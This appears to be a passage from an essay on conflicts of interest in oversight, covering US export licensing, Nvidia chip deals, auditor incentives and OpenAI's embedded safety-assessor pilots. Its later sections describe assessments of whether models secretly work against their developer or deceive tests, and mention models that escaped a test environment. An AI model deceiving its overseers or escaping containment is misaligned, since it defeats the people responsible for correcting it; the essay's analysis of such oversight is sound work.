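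Each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear uses and State at foreign policy. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and may then go to a higher level. Under the current rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, each application must be decided or referred to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information.

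| Body | Chair | Who decides | Who can appeal, within five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | A Commerce civil servant | The chair, after hearing the departments | A Senate-confirmed official of a department that disagrees |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | An assistant secretary of Commerce | A majority of the four departments | The head of a department that disagrees |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretary of Commerce | A majority of the four departments | The head of a department that disagrees |
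| The President | None | The President | Nobody |

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications reach the committee and that departments appeal 5% to 10% of its decisions. If companies file 40,000 applications a year, that makes about 400 disputes and 20 to 40 appeals. One Commerce employee settles the disputes that aren't appealed, except those on a few subjects, such as communications satellites, which the committee decides by vote.

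Kim defends this arrangement. She argues that the chair is a career official who applies written policy as a judge would, and that a department that dislikes the policy should get it changed openly instead of fighting it case by case. That is a good argument where the policy is clear. But Kim also says that departments define "national security" differently when a sale has no obvious military use, and those are the cases where the chair's employer could matter.

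The procedure makes approval easier than refusal. A department that wants to refuse a licence must explain why and cite the law and the regulation that justify refusal, while one that favours approval needn't give reasons. If a department misses the 30-day deadline, the bureau treats it as having no objection. A company facing refusal gets a written explanation, 20 days to respond and a right to appeal. The people whom an approved export might harm get nothing comparable, and they usually don't know about the application.

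These rules are defensible because a government shouldn't be able to block somebody's business by not answering a letter. But in an AI company, a rule that treats silence as consent would let a looser filter go live whenever the safety team was too busy to review it.

### The employee who can refuse to sign

American arms exporters can't apply for a licence until one of their own employees, whom State Department rules call an "empowered official", agrees. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Empowered official*, requires this person to hold a position with authority over policy or management, understand the penalties for breaking export law, and have written power to sign applications. The official may investigate any part of a proposed export and may refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) traces the rule to 1993.

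The power is well designed in one respect. The company needs the official's signature, so a sales director who wants the deal can't go ahead despite the official's objection, whereas OpenAI's leadership can go ahead despite an objection from its Safety Advisory Group. Knowing the criminal penalties should also make an official reluctant to sign a doubtful application as a favour.

The protection against retaliation is weaker than it sounds. The definition sets no penalty for an employer who punishes a refusal, and a manager can pass the official over for promotion two years later without mentioning the refusal. The definition also doesn't stop a company from appointing a second official and asking that person to sign, much as the FDA's leaders kept looking for someone to approve their fast-tracked drugs.

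Evidence that the rule works is hard to find, because the definition doesn't require companies to record refusals or what later happened to the people who refused. The State Department denied only 0.7% of arms export applications in the 2021 fiscal year and approved 81%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The low denial rate could mean that empowered officials stopped the worst applications before the government saw them, but it could also mean that the department is lenient or that companies know what it will accept. The rule shows that a government can write an employee's right to refuse into law, but not whether employees use that right against their bosses.

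### McCaul's review of the bureau

In January 2023 Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and began a review of the bureau. In a letter announcing the review, he complained that officials had been slow to hand over licensing data and planned to ask whether Commerce should keep its role (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The bureau "too often makes business and commerce the priority over national security", according to the results released that December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023).

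The full review, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), supports this with approval figures:

- In 2021 the bureau approved nearly 90% of applications to export items on its control list to China.
- In 2020 nearly 98% of exports to China of items on that list needed no individual licence, or qualified for an exception.
- In the first quarter of 2022 it approved licences worth more than $23 billion for Chinese companies on its Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need special permission to buy American goods. It denied 8% of the applications.

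Former officials blamed the bureau's position inside Commerce. Nazak Nikakhtar, who once ran the bureau, said it saw itself more as an export promotion agency than a security regulator.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already answered some of this in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The bureau publishes its policy for each listed company, so exporters mostly apply for licences they expect to get. Most of the early-2022 licences covered low-technology goods. The dollar values were exporters' estimates for licences that generally last four years, and companies never use many of those licences in full. Sometimes the listed company was only a middleman, and some approvals came with restrictive conditions.

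Most of these are fair points, and the first is the most important. Suppose 1,000 companies want to sell something to China, but 900 don't apply because they know they would be refused. If the bureau approves 90 of the 100 that apply, its approval rate is 90%, although its policy has stopped 91% of the sales. A lax agency could have the same approval rate. Refusal rates for an AI model have the same problem when its users have learned what not to ask.

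Approval rates also depend on whether the total includes applications that the bureau returns without a decision. CSET found an average approval rate of about 92% for exports to China from 2018 to 2022 without these applications, and 73% with them. For example, if the bureau approves 73 applications, denies 6 and returns 21, the rate is 73 out of 79 or, with the returned applications, 73 out of 100.

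Each side cited the version of the figures that suited it. Shepardson reported that Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, told the House that the bureau had denied or returned 30.1% of applications for China. But a returned application isn't necessarily a refusal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) explains that the bureau also returns applications when the exporter withdraws them, forgets a document or doesn't need a licence. In an earlier set of figures on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, the bureau approved about 69% of applications and denied only 2 of 169 outright, according to JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The bureau presumably returned most of the others without a decision, and some of those deals may have fallen through anyway.

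The sides disagree even about how often the bureau approves sales of the most sensitive goods. CSET says it rarely does, but gives no figure. McCaul's review says that by August 2021 the government was approving more than 95% of requests to send China technology controlled for national security reasons. CSET notes that the bureau doesn't publish applications by sensitivity, the breakdown that would help most.

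### When Commerce stood alone

The review's figures for the Operating Committee are better evidence, because they show what happened when departments disagreed about the same application.

| Fiscal year | Cases | Decided without agreement | Of these, approved | Of these, denied | Decided against the majority | Appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 46 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 48 | 19 | 26 |
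| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 47 | 23 | 18 |

Over three years the chair decided 60 cases against the majority of departments, or about 15% of the cases on which the departments disagreed. The review suggests that Commerce abused its position as both chair and member. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether the chair was approving sales that the other departments wanted to stop or stopping sales that they wanted to approve. The share of disputed cases decided against the majority also fell slightly, from 16% in 2017 to 13% in 2019, while the share that the chair approved rose from 59% to 69%.

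Kim's account doesn't fully match these figures either. She wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions had followed unanimous recommendations, but in 2019 the departments failed to agree in 47% of cases.

If Defense, State and Energy all object to a decision by the Operating Committee's chair, they have the votes to overturn it on appeal, because they hold three of the four votes at the next level. McCaul's review argues that they often can't appeal in practice, because five days is too short to prepare a complicated case. It recommends having the Operating Committee itself decide by majority vote. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department analyst whom the review quotes, would go further and treat a tie as a refusal.

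Majority voting on licences wouldn't affect how the bureau classifies goods, and classification may matter more. If staff decide that a product needs no licence, nobody applies for one and the other departments have nothing to vote on. According to the review, the bureau must consult those departments on classifications, but they cannot appeal its decisions, and officials familiar with the process say it routinely ignores their advice. An AI product team would have similar power if it decided which questions counted as biology, even if a safety team reviewed every change to the biology filter.

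The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) later checked whether licensing staff were following the rules. It examined 76 of 17,801 approved licences for China and found none that broke them. It concluded that the approval process was adequate but, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also that the bureau had not done enough to prevent unauthorised releases of technology. If the 76 were a random sample, up to about 4% of all the licences, or roughly 700, could still have been improper. The audit is decent evidence against widespread rule-breaking, but it can't show whether the rules themselves are too generous, which is McCaul's main complaint.

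Weak licensing can have causes other than a conflict of interest, such as a lack of resources. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told a House hearing that it needed at least twice its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). McCaul's review also found it understaffed. Exporters complain that the bureau is too slow. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than half of the responding companies reported average waits of over 180 days, twice the legal limit. Companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. Still, an agency that cared mainly about exports would be unlikely to keep exporters waiting six months, so a staff shortage probably explains part of both the weak licensing and the delays.

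### A share of Nvidia's sales

The government's interest in exports became much more direct in 2025. That April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that Trump began at 50%, Huang proposed 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%.

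The bureau then changed its rules to match. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell H200 chips to China and began judging applications case by case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government announced a 25% tariff on the chips at the same time. The bureau also requires buyers to screen their own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

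The H20 deal is the most troubling part of this, because Nvidia's agreement to pay didn't change the chip or make it any less useful to an army. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected at the time that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

Unlike the FDA's application fees, Nvidia's payments depend on approval, because the company pays only for chips the government lets it sell. If an H200 cost $25,000, approving 100,000 of them would eventually bring in $625 million, and refusing them would bring in nothing. McCaul's review had also proposed letting the bureau charge for licences to pay for enforcement. A flat fee for each application could have raised that money without rewarding approval.

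The President negotiated the deal himself and also hears the last appeal, so a Defense Secretary who wanted to block a sale to Tencent, the Chinese internet company, might have to ask Trump to give up money he had personally bargained for. Licensing officers don't get a share of the revenue, and the sum is small for a government that spends trillions, but they can feel pressure that has nothing to do with revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

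The administration has reasons for the policy besides money. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", and Huang put the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. Administration officials have also argued that selling somewhat older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill requiring licences for certain chip exports. According to ArcaMax, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the country against China.

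The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had made a related argument under President Biden, that an American refusal may achieve little and may damage American industry when a comparable product is available abroad. The same reasoning made some of Fable's cybersecurity refusals look pointless, and it is sound when the products are comparable. It is doubtful here because companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million American chips to China, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

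The bureau had approved 879,868 of those, about a quarter, by November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 were H200s. The approved buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the buyers joined the list only after the bureau had approved their licences. The approvals came within six months, according to the headline of the Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

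Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China's government was part of the reason. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), it let in the first deliveries, for Tencent and ByteDance, only in August, and most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland. So it is too early to judge the military harm, and the US government can't have collected much money from these sales by the summer.

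It is also hard to know how far the revenue influenced the decisions. A government that wanted only its 25% would have approved more than a quarter of the chips, unless the rest were still pending. Johnson (2026) also reported, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, that the bureau tightened its rules on sales to overseas data centres in November 2026. The trade policy alone might have produced the same approvals. But this uncertainty is itself a drawback of the arrangement. If the government took no share, critics would have one less reason to doubt an official who approved a sale to Alibaba and defended it on its merits.

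Outsiders can at least see some of the decisions. A 2018 law lets the leaders of the relevant congressional committees demand licensing records, and Congressman Gregory Meeks's office says he and Senator Elizabeth Warren used that power to ask about the chip sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who succeeded McCaul as chairman, published the November figures even though his own party's President had made the deal.

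The conflict may soon grow. Cameron reports that in December 2026 Trump said he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. The government would then gain from every chip the company sold, whether or not it had negotiated a share of the sale.

### Two agencies that the government broke up

One remedy is to take licensing away from the department that promotes exports. Defense News (2023) reported that congressional staff considered moving the licensing bureau to the Pentagon or elsewhere. The American government has broken up at least two other agencies because they both promoted and regulated an industry.

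The Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also decided whether the stations were safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

Just over four years after the new commission opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. Many of them had come from the old agency and kept the same colleagues and habits. The old agency had approved the reactor's construction, and the new commission had approved its operation.

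No American power reactor has had such a serious accident since. After 1979, regulators and the industry overhauled operator training and emergency procedures, and the power companies set up their own inspection body. Those changes responded directly to what had gone wrong at the plant, and they probably did more for safety than splitting the agency, though nobody can test this.

Separating promotion from regulation can also create the opposite bias, toward refusal. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have long argued that it is held responsible for accidents but not for the clean power stations that companies never build. In 2024, fifty years after taking promotion away from the regulator, Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

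The Minerals Management Service is closer to the Nvidia case because raising revenue was part of its job. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that revenue had become the service's dominant aim, and that its inspectors lacked the money and technical knowledge to keep up with deepwater drilling.

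By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into an office that collected the money, a bureau that managed leases and a bureau that enforced safety. Rig inspectors no longer worked for an agency that earned royalties from the rigs they inspected. But in 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau's later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement. Interior had also written stricter drilling rules after the spill, so a fall in accidents would not show that the split had worked.

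Neither case is good evidence on whether splitting an agency makes the public safer, because both governments acted after years of criticism or a disaster and changed several things at once. The cases do suggest that reorganising an agency removes a conflicting motive without adding skill. An export bureau at the Pentagon would no longer have to promote sales, but it would still need the staff Wolf wanted to hire. It would also hear much more about the Chinese army than about an Ohio machine-tool company losing its customers.

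## Who chooses and pays the checker: auditors and outside AI assessors

A government or company can leave a decision with the same department and bring in an outsider to check it, instead of moving the decision to another department. An AI company could hire auditors to test whether its biology filter still catches what it should. But if the company chooses and pays the auditors, they have their own reasons to please it.

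### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay whatever fee the two agreed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random, over two years:

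- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Technicians went back and re-measured a random sample of each auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the factories that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit on particulates (dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract the least attention.

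Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on factories assigned to them than on factories that had hired them, so better auditors can't explain the result.

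An invented example shows why the changes may need to be combined. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a factory and expects to keep the contract for nine more years by passing it every time. An honest failure would cost the auditor 90 in lost profit. If technicians recheck one reading in five, the penalty for a false pass has to be above 450 to make honesty more profitable. Random assignment removes the lost profit, because the factory can't drop the auditor. But the auditor could still stay at home and make up a number. If that saves 5, a penalty above 25 is enough to prevent it.

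Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The flat fee was also more than many factories had been paying, so some auditors may have become more honest partly because they could afford to do the work.

More checking doesn't always help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues describe another experiment in Gujarat, in which government inspectors visited randomly chosen factories much more often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator already sent inspectors to the factories it suspected most, so many of the extra visits went to factories with less to find.

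The audit experiment is the best evidence that a checker's incentives change what the checker reports, and that honest reports can change behaviour. This was possible in Gujarat because the law set a numerical limit that a second technician could remeasure, and because the regulator could punish a factory that broke it. An AI company could meet the first condition by having a second team repeat the tests on its filter, provided that someone else chose the attacks. The second condition is harder to meet, because most AI companies can ignore a critical report.

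### Two departments of one rating agency

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, studied a case even closer to joint ownership. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a bundle of loans and bonds that a bank divides into layers and sells to investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank paid an agency to rate each layer and could take its next deal to a rival if it disliked the rating. One department of the agency rated new deals, and another, the surveillance group, monitored those deals after the sale.

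Griffin and Tang found that the department rating new deals made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance group did about matters such as how likely the underlying loans were to default. The differences helped to predict which CDOs the agency would later downgrade, which suggests that the surveillance group's assumptions were more accurate.

Both departments belonged to one company and depended on the same banks for their salaries, but only one could lose a deal by being strict. This is fairly good evidence that a company can get a more honest estimate from staff who don't have to win the customer. However, it comes from a single agency, and nobody assigned the staff at random. The surveillance group may also have known a little more, because it looked at each deal later.

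A second paper by Griffin and Tang, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), shows how the favourable ratings came about. In a sample of 916 CDOs, a leading agency often made the layer rated AAA, the top rating, larger than its main model supported. Deals that did badly in the model tended to get the largest adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. Adjustments can be justified, since an analyst may know something the model misses, but if analysts were correcting random errors in the model, the adjustments should have gone in both directions.

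The surveillance group's caution didn't protect investors, because the group reviewed deals after the bank had sold them. A safety team that reviews a filter a month after launch would also be too late to prevent harm during that month.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and sold it advice. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. Enron had been hiding debts in companies it controlled, and went bankrupt in December 2001.

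Andersen had a separate group of technical experts who advised its auditors on difficult questions. One of them, Carl Bass, correctly objected to some of Enron's accounting. But the partners in charge of the Enron account, who were responsible for keeping Enron as a client, could overrule the group and did so. In early 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen stopped him from advising on the company.

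Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed who controls an American company's auditor:

- A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- The auditor can't sell the same client bookkeeping, internal auditing and several other services.
- The partner leading the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
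- A senior member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The company still pays for its own audit. Congress relied on directors who don't run the business and on inspectors who check auditors' work, rather than having someone else choose the auditor and pay the fee, as the Gujarat experiment later did. A compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers funds the inspectors, so no single company can cut off their money.

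Auditors' consulting work may have done less harm than the Enron scandal suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked at American companies in financial trouble. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive another year has to warn investors, which the client wants to avoid. If consulting fees corrupted auditors, those who earned the most from consulting should have given fewer warnings. The researchers found no significant link between warnings and either consulting fees or total fees. They suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and a ruined reputation more than they valued the extra business.

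Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied a less visible judgement and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, they found more signs of managers manipulating reported profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. Other researchers challenged that result, but the two findings could both be right, because everyone can see the auditor's mistake when a client goes bankrupt six months after getting no warning, while few people ever notice a slightly generous estimate of profits.

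Neither paper can show what happens when the client doesn't pay the auditor at all, because every auditor in both samples earned at least an audit fee from the company. The explanation that DeFond and colleagues offer is only partly reassuring for AI. An assessor will be embarrassed to have passed a filter that an amateur breaks the next day, but probably not one that is slightly too loose about biology.

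### Three lines of responsibility

Large companies also check themselves. Many banks divide the work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the staff who run the business, who manage the risks they create. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who examine whether the other two are doing their jobs. They report to the board so that managers can't easily silence them.

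Schuett (2023), in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, applies the three-lines model to AI companies, with researchers and product developers as the first line and risk, legal and compliance staff as the second. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argues that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He also warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team and that audits slow a company down.

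A product team might run a biology filter and propose changes to its cut-off. A risk team would set a minimum catch rate and could object to a change. An internal auditor might then pick 20 of the year's changes at random and check whether the risk team had seen each one before it went live. If the risk team had seen only 12, the auditor could tell the board that the procedure was failing without needing to know the right cut-off.

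After the financial crisis, the British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the three-lines-of-defence model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibility had become blurred, and risk and compliance staff lacked the standing to challenge traders. Each line can assume that another will catch a mistake. A product engineer may loosen a rule expecting the risk team to object, while the risk team may approve it because the engineer knows the product better.

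Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions*, found weaknesses in all three existing lines of defence. Pay in the first line often rewarded risk-taking, the second line often lacked independence or skill, and internal auditors, the third line, could misjudge which risks mattered. They proposed adding external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line, working closely with the internal auditors.

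In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model, dropped the words "of defense" from its name, and allowed companies to combine the first two lines' roles. A company could therefore claim to follow the model while one team both ran and monitored a filter, as long as internal auditors stayed independent. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter because its standard arrangement keeps the monitoring executive out of product development. Schuett's case for the model also rests mostly on its use in other industries, since nobody has tested it with an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

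### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic's ban on financial and family ties for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports follows the logic of auditing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to approve the reviewers it requests is similar to the way independent directors choose an American company's auditor. This right prevents managers from quietly picking a friend, though Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

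Strict rules can also shrink the pool of reviewers. Few people outside the AI companies know enough to judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for one of those companies or have friends and partners who work there. The FDA saw the same problem with doctors who serve on committees that monitor drug trials.

A reviewer who reads a report can check only what its authors chose to include. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

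Outsiders had been testing early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to the company's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR had also examined several developers' most capable internal models early in 2026. Under the terms in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself.

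AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, called for evaluators who don't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Companies should invite several organisations at once and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could remove sensitive details from a report only for a few listed reasons, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time. The signatories also wanted funding to continue after an unflattering report, which would serve the same purpose as removing the 90 in lost business from the Gujarat example.

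### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
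| Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inside of models | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with no fee |

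Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks but pays no fee. It must approve the participating Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff can see several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

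Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to remove private information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If its staff found that an unreleased model constantly lied to its testers, they could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which gets the complete report, but they couldn't tell the public. OpenAI has some good reasons for secrecy, since details of an unreleased model could help rivals. But the restriction is broader than the Forum's letter would allow, because it covers every such result, sensitive or not.

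An assessor that works without a fee may still care about the company's opinion. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Access is valuable to a research lab, and OpenAI can withhold it, much as a Gujarat factory could withhold next year's contract from its auditor. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests partly offsets this pressure, because the public would learn if the company cut off a critic.

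Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that companies should generally pay evaluators a fair market price, and that evaluators should refuse grants or investments from companies they test. Apollo won't accept pay that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. This is close to how accountants work. Charging for evaluations lets an organisation hire good people without relying on donors, but the company being tested can still choose another firm next time.

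Goodfire looks least like an independent auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's researchers may still make the models safer by helping to fix faults, but the public should give their verdict on the safety of OpenAI's models less weight than METR's.

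If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page, notes that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two exceptions is Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Appealing to the committee is therefore better than appealing to the head of product, but the committee lacks a regulator's independence.

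### How much the assessors can see

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as scoped and stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's staff need to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx was mainly concerned about access to employees, because they can tell an assessor what the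 assessor has missed. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the team stopped using a test because the model kept failing it, which official documents are unlikely to mention.

Even if Apollo hears such a story, it can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can report a refusal to confirm something and describe how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections work best when the assessor already knows what is missing, and the rules on conversations make that less likely.

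OpenAI says it is giving deep access to sensitive models and tools, and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. It told NPR that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. This is a fair argument for a first attempt. OpenAI invited the assessors voluntarily, and a company whose models recently escaped from a test environment has reason to be careful about who gets into its systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise.

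Apollo became more critical once the work was under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The complaint is evidence that access was seriously limited, but also of Apollo's independence, because few accountants would publicly criticise a client during an audit.

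The pilots also have little to do with everyday refusals. In September, OpenAI had listed four areas it wanted outsiders to assess. One was whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them and stop models from helping with biological and cyber attacks, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). But the first phase concentrates on models during training and internal use. As OpenAI describes the four tasks, a product manager could loosen the public biology filter during the pilots, and none of the four organisations would be responsible for detecting the change.

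The September document also gives companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible when the problem is a hole in a filter, since publishing it early would help attackers, but the delay would mostly help executives if the assessor found that they had ignored their safety staff.

Assessors can't make a company act on what they find, either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilots began that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. In Gujarat, the factories knew the regulator would read the report. OpenAI's assessors report to the public and to a board committee, which can press management to respond, but the published terms don't require OpenAI to hold a launch for them.

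But they can influence opinion. In early November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reported that the assessment had alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new laws.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to help them. Shortly before the pilots began, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

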